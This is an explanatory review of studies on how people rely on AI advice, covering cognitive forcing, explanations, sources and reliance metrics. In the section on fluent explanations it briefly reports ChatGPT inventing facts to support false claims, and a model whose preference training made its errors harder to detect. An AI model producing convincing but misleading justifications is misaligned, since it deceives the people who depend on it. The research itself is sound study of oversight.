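How could people catch more of the AI's errors without getting more answers right overall? Some of the gain must have been lost on meals where the AI was right. If $A$ is accuracy on all meals and $W$ accuracy where the AI is wrong, accuracy where it is right is

$$R = \frac{A - 0.25\,W}{0.75}$$

For finding the ingredient to remove, this gives about 72% with plain explanations and 67% with forcing. These figures are rough because the published averages are adjusted for who saw which designs. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise states that forcing lowered reliance on right advice as well as wrong, and treats forcing as one way to change the effort of thinking a decision through.

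This makes underreliance a serious objection to cognitive forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right. If those changes stayed the same with a better AI, forcing would lower total accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time, and would lower it by nearly 4 points if the AI was right 95% of the time. Catching one wrong diagnosis may still justify several unnecessary rejections of good advice, but the designer has to know which error is worse, and forcing everyone on every case is an imprecise way to trade one for the other.

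### People who like to think

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. They used a four-item questionnaire to measure need for cognition, a stable trait (how much someone enjoys mental effort), and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% in the high group (p = .002). In the low group it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The high group was already better at the task, so an interface that helps them most could widen the gap.

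The inequality looks smaller on the simpler half of the task. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient. Their success rate rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The researchers tested the effect of forcing within each group, which is weaker evidence of unequal benefit than directly testing whether the two gains differed.

With plain explanations, people high in need for cognition, meaning they enjoy mental effort, accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people low in it, who made more mistakes of their own instead. Enjoying mental effort evidently didn't protect people from bad advice when the interface showed it immediately.

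The high group also rated forcing lower than plain explanations. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, both significant drops. Ratings in the low group did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter forcing might suit people who are less inclined to think hard, since they would benefit from it and might not mind it.

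### An explanation without a recommendation

If forcing works by making people analyse explanations, people should learn something from them. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used learning as an indirect measure of engagement. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on a nutritional fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. There were three questions on each fact: one before any help, one with help, and one afterwards. The score for learning was the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

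$$c = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{1 - \text{before}}$$

where "before" and "after" are proportions of correct answers. If the score fell, the researchers divided the change by the "before" score instead. They measured the immediate benefit of the help in the same way.

Three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people, each tested one form of AI help. All three also included questions with no AI help, where people learned whether they had been right, with or without an explanation.

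| AI help | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback | Learning with feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three forms of help improved decisions while people had them. But only explanations without a recommendation, which left people to work out which meal the explanation supported, led them to learn significantly more than right-or-wrong feedback did. The result held in a replication with new participants. People high in need for cognition again gained more, with a learning score of 0.388 against 0.255 for the rest.

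The researchers had expected people to learn from answering before they saw the AI's advice, but they found no such learning. This fits poorly with the theory behind cognitive forcing. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance because people think harder about what they already know and then stick to it. If so, people would reject more advice without examining it more closely.

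The experiments on the explanation-only design used a simulated AI that was always right, so they could not show whether people would catch a wrong explanation. Participants chose between only two meals, so "avocados are a significant source of fat" came close to giving the answer. An explanation that doesn't name the conclusion would leave the reader much more to do in a diagnosis with many candidates. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in this design but to the recommended answer in the other AI designs, which may have drawn more attention to the explanation.

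Interfaces can also withhold too much information. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which showing people part of the AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing them the complete solution reduced it more. A partial solution makes people do more of the work but gives them less to check.

### Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI

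Answering first is different for experts because they have more knowledge of their own to defend. In Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), *Who Goes First?*, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, while the other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing them. The AI gave its confidence in every finding and put a red flag on those at 60% or higher.

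Those who answered first agreed with the AI on slightly fewer findings, 89% compared with 91% (p = .04). They marked 65% of the findings the AI had flagged as present, compared with 71% for the others. They almost never changed their minds, revising 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI.

Answering first did not make the radiologists better at diagnosis. Accuracy was 90% for those who answered first, 91% for those who saw the AI at once, and 94% for the AI alone. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, radiologists who answered first were a little less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and a little more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). The differences are small and the groups tiny, but the pattern matches the meal experiment, where people also agreed less with the AI on both good and bad advice.

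Earlier studies of the same design also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which answering first marginally improved performance, and one of their own in which it made no detectable difference.

Unlike the radiologists, the lay participants in Gajos and Mamykina's experiment who answered first did revise, and their final answers were significantly better than their initial ones. The radiologists may have been more confident in their own readings, or reluctant to reopen a case they had finished. Either way, asking experts to answer first seems to risk leading them to ignore the AI's advice. The radiologists who answered first also rated the AI's assessments as less useful.

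*AI Watchdog* cites a more direct failure of forcing in psychiatry. In an experiment with 373 participants, three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about a patient's risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

### Forcing with language-model assistants

Assistants built on large language models give advice in fluent prose and can write whole drafts, so users have more to check and designers have more ways to withhold the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer two hard LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group then saw ordinary advice, while another saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. For the LSAT questions, this advice paraphrased the option it supported, and for the jars,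 it left out the last step of the calculation.

On the LSAT questions, people who had to work out the answer rejected wrong advice more often than those who saw ordinary advice. They also followed right advice less often, though not significantly. Their ratio of good to bad switches was not significantly better, and they took longer. People often relied too much on ordinary advice, even though everyone had answered alone first. Across all groups, LSAT accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after the advice. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

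In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that an AI had written for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained planted errors. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

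According to the paper's abstract, the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". It led to less overreliance than the what-if question (p = .008), but not significantly less than clicking "Proceed". In a simple comparison, accuracy was highest with the assumptions question, but a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found lower odds of accurate feedback with it than in the control group (p = .002). Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment is poor evidence for preferring either question to a plain button.

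How much time people have may matter more than the design. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own wrote better essays than those who had a chatbot from the start. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did better, so making people think first might do harm in a setting such as an emergency department. The group that began on their own also included people who never got the chatbot, so their advantage with 30 minutes came from independent work and not necessarily from using the chatbot better later.

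### Time, dislike and the choice of cases

Forcing takes up users' time and patience to varying degrees. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made users draft their own response before it replied, and another showed its answer only while they held down four keys. All six increased workload and the time taken compared with an ordinary chatbot, but they also gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own. Chen and Gero had dropped a long waiting period during development because it might feel like a punishment in a quick conversation. The radiologists, however, took about 190 seconds per image on average whether or not they answered first.

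Buçinca has said that participants disliked the forcing designs, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, but in her experiment average trust and preference were only slightly lower than with plain explanations, and neither difference was significant. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the system less tended to do better when it was wrong. In the same article, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts that doctors and lawyers may accept the extra effort when the stakes are high, while consumers will abandon a system that demands it, even if it improves their decisions.

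Buçinca and colleagues proposed using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would save time and limit the loss of good advice, but the system would have to predict when its advice is likely to be wrong and the person is likely to do better. If it could predict that, it could also warn the person instead.

A trial with doctors tested something close to such a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average from three different language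 models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians did not have to wait or answer first, and the traffic light indicated which recommendations deserved suspicion, whereas the forcing designs leave people to work that out for themselves.

### Is intuition the problem?

Miller doubts that intuitive thinking is the problem. He draws on naturalistic decision-making, a field that Gary Klein and others developed from the 1980s by studying people such as fire commanders at work. Experienced people in these studies seldom list options and compare them. They recognise a situation as familiar, think of an action that would work, and check it by imagining what would happen. Since they often decide well this way, interrupting their intuition could remove what they contribute to the decision.

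Buçinca and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that recognising patterns from long experience is an important part of expertise and that good decisions need both kinds of thinking. Their experiment can't settle the matter, because online workers choosing substitutes for carbohydrates had no such experience to draw on. The radiologists did, and their results give Miller some support. For critical findings, which need immediate care, radiologists who saw the AI at once marked flagged findings as present about as often as those who had answered first (67% against 65%). For other findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. The radiologists who saw the AI at once seem to have resisted its influence without forcing where it mattered most, although the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the results.

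Miller also argues that cognitive forcing leaves the tool's basic design unchanged. It may push people to consider more options, but the tool still explains only the option it chose. He proposes instead that the tool give evidence about the options the person is considering.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people reason with data, raised a different doubt on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. She wrote that if interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, they may not have been paying attention in the first place, and we learn little from the result about how to help people who are. She thinks the harder cases are probably those where people reason deliberately from mistaken beliefs. In a follow-up comment, she suggested using cognitive forcing as a baseline to estimate how much attention alone can improve decisions. A cleverer explanation or display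 should have to improve them more.

The meal experiment allows a rough estimate of this. When the AI was wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people with plain explanations found it 8% of the time, a loss of 41 points. Forcing recovered 19 of those points. Inattention may explain more than those 19 points, since people can wait 30 seconds without thinking. But a wrong suggestion may also mislead people who are paying attention.

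Hullman's baseline also matters for interpreting the language-model trials. The physicians' traffic light was compared with recommendations alone, so some of its benefit could have come from making them stop and look, whatever colour it showed. Bo and colleagues included a comparison similar to the missing one. One group saw the same reminder to verify the advice on every question, and another saw highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good to bad switches on the LSAT questions, and neither intervention did so on the bean-jar task.

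## When an explanation makes wrong advice easier to spot

Getting people to examine advice more carefully helps only if they can then tell when it is wrong. Around 2022, some researchers therefore shifted their focus from how carefully people examine advice to the explanations that come with it. They suspected that most explanations in earlier experiments had done little to help people check an answer.

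Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues developed one version of this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their view, people choose to overrely on AI, not always consciously, by weighing effort against reward. They can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort but produces a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. Or they can engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. For example, people rarely use an automatically suggested reply in an important email to their boss, because the harm from a bad reply could far outweigh the effort saved.

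The paper gives no formula for this choice, but a simple one shows how it works. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability $q$, a correct answer is worth $b$, and checking takes effort worth $k$ and always reveals the right answer. Checking then pays when

$$q\,b > k$$

If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking is worth a fifth of a cent when a correct answer earns one cent, and ten cents when it earns 50 cents. An explanation can help by lowering $k$. The formula also predicts that people will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as an AI gets better, because $q$ shrinks and checking is worth less. The experiments did not test this prediction.

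Earlier null results fit this account fairly well. Reading an argument for an LSAT answer takes about as much effort as working through the question. Someone who sees which ingredients the AI found in a meal still has to estimate how much each contributes. Most people can judge a beer review easily, so an explanation saves them little effort. In all three cases, the explanation leaves $k$ about the same.

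### Five experiments with mazes

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes because they could adjust the difficulty. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them reachable from the start. They recruited 731 online participants for five experiments. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilots. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

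The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Drawing the path made no noticeable difference on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, on medium ones (25 by 25). On large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance. In an exploratory analysis, it also made people's answers on the large mazes more accurate, which suggests that they got better at telling right advice from wrong rather than just rejecting more of it.

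The second experiment varied how much effort the explanation took to use. Another 170 people saw the AI's path as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on), and the researchers compared them with those who had seen it drawn in the first experiment. People relied less on wrong advice with the drawing than with the list. The list contained the same information as the drawing but was no better than having no explanation. The comparison would have been stronger if the researchers had assigned people to the two groups at the same time.

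In the third experiment, 31 new participants saw versions that made errors more obvious on large mazes. For 16 participants, the path stopped where it hit a wall. For the other 15, it continued in blue. None of those 15 accepted a wrong answer, but the group was very small and the blue line was almost an error warning. A system that can colour the path blue has already detected the error and could withhold the answer instead.

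In the fourth experiment, all 114 participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They relied less on wrong advice when the reward was higher.

| More overreliance with | than with | Mazes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | drawn path | small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Answer only | drawn path | medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
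| Answer only | drawn path | large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path | drawn path | medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path | drawn path | large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1 cent | 50 cents | large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The estimates are on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no difference, but the one for medium mazes is also compatible with a sizeable benefit from the drawn path.

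The last experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants chose between doing a maze with the AI's answer alone for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for less, at first 50 credits. The pay for using the explanation rose each time they turned it down and fell each time they took it. The measure was how many credits they were still willing to give up after five choices. They gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one.

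Together the experiments are good evidence that overreliance responds to effort and reward, but weaker evidence about explanations in general. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used perfect explanations, which people could check knowing only that a path can't go through a wall. They acknowledged that highlighted words or image patches give people much less information about whether an answer is true.

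### Paths that prove themselves and charts that don't

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues more generally that an explanation can lead to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A drawn path does this, because following it to the exit takes far less time than searching the maze. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

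A loan officer looking at a bar chart of feature weights can question whether low income deserves so much weight, but can't tell from the chart whether this applicant would repay.

Highlighted text can be enough to check an AI's answer to one question but not to another. Fok and Weld give two examples. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. If an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the highlights look convincing, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to find out that it calls the film terrible.

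On this account, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A valid path through the maze is just as useful even if the AI found the exit another way.

Perfect verification would be valuable even with a poor AI. If a person accepts the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise solves the problem alone, their accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)\,h$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy and $h$ the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. An explanation that merely persuaded them to follow this AI more often would make both worse.

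As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where they judged that it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed the same benefit, and in those three, people who saw only recommendations and confidence scores also achieved it. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. Their table also includes only the feature-importance explanations from the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which it counts as a failure. It leaves out the photographs of similar meals, which helped people notice the AI's mistakes even though they did not prove how much fat a meal contained.

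### When checking is partial or the explanation is wrong

Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree. They expect that drawing 90% of a path through a maze would still help, because it leaves little to search. They expect a drawn path to help less when the question is which of three exits has the shortest path. A path to the recommended exit would show only that people can reach that exit. To compare the exits, they would need the shortest path to each one. Neither the maze experiments nor Fok and Weld tested these conjectures.

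An explanation can also let people confirm correct advice without letting them rule out wrong advice. If the AI's path to an exit goes through a wall, the exit may still be right, because another path may lead to it. The maze experiments avoided this problem. The AI's path was broken whenever its exit was wrong and never when it was right, so anyone who noticed a broken path could safely reject the advice.

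Real systems can be right for the wrong reason. Someone who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer, or solve the problem from scratch and save no time. Systems can also give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review. An explanation can be bad enough to clearly discredit the answer, such as when a lung cancer classifier highlights something outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such cases are rare.

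People sometimes have to decide before an answer can be verified. Nobody can know in advance whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default, and many of the experiments used predictions like these. The meal photograph example suggests that explanations can still help in such cases by offering weaker evidence, provided that it bears on the answer and not only on the AI's reasoning.

### What people use to overrule an AI

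Chen and colleagues studied what people do with such evidence. They asked 26 people to think aloud while judging either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions matched an online biography. Each person judged 16 cases alone and later repeated them with an AI's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, LIME showed which features had most influenced the prediction. For the other eight, the explanation showed the two most similar training cases, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

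Participants drew on three kinds of intuition to overrule the AI:

- **The outcome:** one participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that hauling goods can pay well.
- **The features:** people rejected predictions when they disagreed with how much a feature counted, or saw that the case differed from a supposedly similar one.
- **The AI's limits:** people became suspicious when the AI had been wrong on the similar cases, gave weight to gender, or faced an unusual biography.

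Feature weights tended to interfere with the first kind. On biographies, the weights appeared as coloured highlights over the text itself, and one participant complained that they made her "think less". People with weak intuitions about a case often looked for something wrong in the explanation, found nothing they could judge, and accepted the prediction. People found it easier to set similar cases aside until they had formed their own view. Similar cases could also teach them something new, such as that an organisation named in a biography was related to teaching.

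| How often people reached the right answer | Income, feature weights | Income, similar cases | Biographies, feature weights | Biographies, similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 60.6% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| AI wrong, person right when alone | 42.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 75.0% |
| AI wrong, person wrong when alone | 4.0% | 28.6% | 9.1% | 21.1% |
| AI right, person right when alone | 91.7% | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |
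| AI right, person wrong when alone | 70.6% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 58.3% |

The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases, and people alone scored 61.1% on incomes and 60.0% on biographies. People who were shown similar cases did better than either the AI or people alone. They were correct more often than they would have been unaided when the AI was right, and their accuracy did not fall measurably when it was wrong, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. With feature weights, people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the main change was in how often they accepted advice. The one drawback of similar cases was that people whose own first answer had been wrong were less likely to take right advice.

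Each task had only about 13 participants, most of whom knew a lot about machine learning, and everyone saw just three wrong predictions with each kind of explanation. Chen and colleagues called the quantitative analysis exploratory. Nobody saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the experiment can't show what either kind of explanation added. The similar cases also showed whether the AI had been right about comparable people, which the feature weights did not. In this experiment, whenever the AI had been wrong on both similar cases, its current prediction was wrong too, and people usually heeded that warning.

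Perhaps showing the AI's local track record in any form would have worked as well. But people must have put some thought into using the similar cases, because copying their correct answers would have scored only 63% on incomes and 60% on biographies.

### Fluent explanations and their sources

A language model's explanation is usually a paragraph arguing for its answer, whether or not the model arrived at the answer that way. An early test, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), used a version of ChatGPT that is now long out of date. Eighty online workers each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool others. Given relevant Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

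For yes-or-no judgements, subtracting the share of wrong advice people agree with from the share of right advice they agree with helps to separate discrimination from acceptance. Someone who agrees with both equally often scores zero.

| Shown with the claim | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
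| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

People who didn't see ChatGPT's verdict could still happen to agree with it, and the table counts those cases too.

Accuracy was almost the same with ChatGPT's explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), compared with 59% without help. But the explanation made people agree more often with both right and wrong verdicts, whereas the passages made them agree more often with right verdicts and slightly less often with wrong ones. The passages therefore helped people more in telling right verdicts from wrong ones, though reading them took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. The explanations still helped some people spot errors. Among those who saw only the explanation and correctly rejected a wrong verdict, the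 most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself.

Showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, instead of a single explanation, made people agree less with its wrong verdicts (p = .009) but also less with its right ones (p = .008). ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so people's overall accuracy works out to about 69%, lower than with a single explanation. ChatGPT sometimes invented facts to support the false side. Showing the explanation with the passages was not significantly better than showing the passages alone. Si and colleagues had only 16 people in each group, so they could have missed moderate differences.

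For nearly a fifth of the claims, the passages lacked some of the evidence people needed, and ChatGPT's verdicts were also less accurate on those claims.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources with more people. Their 308 participants each answered eight hard yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which got half of them right. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search elsewhere.

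| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The differences start below zero because the researchers had picked questions that most people guess wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, more with the right ones, but the study reports no significant difference between the two increases. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones (p = .002 for the contrast), so they helped people tell the two apart. The practical gain was modest. Averaged over right and wrong answers, accuracy was 44.5% with the bare answer and 52.6% with sources, where chance is 50%.

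A designer might still want to add explanations to sources. Compared with people who had only sources, people with both scored 6.5 points higher when Theta was right and 8.7 points lower when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, adding explanations would raise overall accuracy for any assistant that is right more than about 57% of the time, although people would be less likely to catch its errors.

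According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), this experiment shows that cues that make checking easier work differently from cues that make an answer seem more authoritative. That would fit the maze experiments well, but the sources seem to have acted as both kinds of cue. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and several wrote that the presence of sources made answers more credible. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. People who click may simply be more careful, so this comparison can't show how much reading the sources helped. The links were also real and relevant, which assistants outside the experiment can't guarantee.

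Contradictions also helped a little. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave figures that work out at about half. People still agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations (p = .002). None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so Kim and colleagues could not test whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers.

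In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanation were worse at noticing errors in AI-generated answers, even though they didn't trust the explanation more than other aids, such as the source document. They did trust the AI that produced the answers more.

Better models may not make wrong advice easier to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a score for how well a model's reasoning helps readers judge its answers. They sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is correct and whether a reader judges it correctly without the reasoning, then average readers' accuracy with the reasoning across the groups. This stops a reader from scoring well by accepting everything from a model that is usually right. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to get lower scores, mainly because readers were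 worse at spotting their wrong answers. For one model, training on people's preferences between answers made its errors in school arithmetic harder to detect.

Two methods did raise the score. For mathematics, the researchers compared a solution with alternative attempts and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added results from outside fact-checking. Rewording the reasoning or adding statements of confidence did not help, because neither gave the reader anything new to check. But most of the readers in these tests were other language models. Nineteen students who judged answers to competition mathematics problems were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The models Zhu and colleagues chose as stand-ins agreed only moderately with the students.

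### When two assessments of a car agree

AI systems that combine images, text and figures can also show what they concluded from each input separately, and a disagreement might warn the user. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and some also saw the two separate verdicts. Half of all participants saw written explanations for the verdicts they were shown.

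The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the advice was right.

| Shown with the combined verdict | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
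| Separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts, all with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

People made more right decisions, but the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice hardly changed. Their decisions improved mostly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, and no group reached the 75% that the AI scored alone. Explanations significantly improved decisions in the preregistered one-sided test (p = .025), but their effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Separate verdicts made people accept right advice more often (p = .004) and reject wrong advice less often (p = .040).

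When the separate verdicts agreed, seeing them made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of right advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing verdicts that disagreed changed almost nothing. Participants apparently treated two matching verdicts as independent confirmation, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. The verdicts also showed how the system had reached its advice but gave no new evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues connect this to Fok and Weld's argument.

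Disagreement was uninformative by design, so people who ignored it were not making a mistake. They also got no outcome feedback, which might have taught them when to doubt the advice. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they disagree, so that agreement can't falsely reassure people. Judging by these results, this would avoid the harm but wouldn't help people catch errors. They also suggest telling people what a disagreement means for the reliability of the advice, but that would require a system whose internal disagreements predict its mistakes.

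## Measuring appropriate reliance, 2022 to 2026

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues counted responses to right and wrong advice separately. Only these separate counts let them see that people were mostly just accepting more of the AI's advice, because people would have seemed to be judging it better if accuracy had been the only measure. If the AI later gets worse, people who merely accept more of its advice will make worse decisions too.

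Two officers can get the same score while relying on the classifier very differently. In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, the officer and the classifier are both right on 60, only the classifier is right on 20, and only the officer is right on 10. Suppose officers always keep an answer the classifier agrees with. Ana takes the classifier's advice on 15 of the 20 applications where it would correct her and resists it on 4 of the 10 where it would mislead her, so she gets 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 right. Ben takes the good advice on 18 of the 20 but resists the bad advice on only 1 of the 10, so he also gets 60 + 18 + 1 = 79 right.

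### Two rates instead of one score

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed reporting those two proportions side by side. A person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person ends up with the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which the person's final answer is still right. On the loan applications, an officer's score is

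$$60 + 20 \times \text{RAIR} + 10 \times \text{RSR}$$

A third officer, Cara, takes good advice as often as Ana but resists bad advice twice as often.

| Officer | RAIR | RSR | Applications right | Agreed with the classifier when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.75 | 0.40 | 79 | 16 of 20 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.10 | 79 | 19 of 20 |
| Cara | 0.75 | 0.80 | 83 | 12 of 20 |

Only Cara beats the classifier's 80. She catches 8 of its errors and rejects 5 of its good recommendations, while Ana catches 4 and rejects 5. An officer beats the classifier when the errors she catches outnumber the good recommendations she rejects, which here means that $10 \times \text{RSR}$ must exceed $20 \times (1 - \text{RAIR})$. Schemmer and colleagues give this as the general condition for complementary performance. That condition is enough when the AI is more accurate than the person. When the person is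 more accurate, the pair must also beat the person.

The last column of the table shows how often people agree with the AI when it is wrong, which is a simpler and very common measure. Ana agreed with 16 of the AI's 20 errors, but she would have got 10 of those 16 wrong without any AI. Even an officer whom the classifier never misled would agree with it on half of its errors. Schemmer and colleagues also think it is ethically worse to talk a doctor out of a correct diagnosis than to fail to correct a wrong one.

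Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because the final answer can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same restriction. As a result, neither rate will change if an explanation makes an officer more confident in a mistake that she and the classifier share.

The two rates also give a quick test of discrimination. Someone who pays no attention to the quality of the advice, and switches in a fraction $p$ of all disagreements, has a RAIR of $p$ and an RSR of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. Ben's rates do exactly that, so he isn't discriminating at all. Ana's add up to 1.15 and Cara's to 1.55. (Signal detection theory, from psychology, separates discrimination from willingness to accept more formally.)

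### What the two rates found about explanations

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on a task of detecting fake hotel reviews. They analysed data from 199 online participants, who each judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. About half of the participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that most influenced the verdict. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on half of those in the study.

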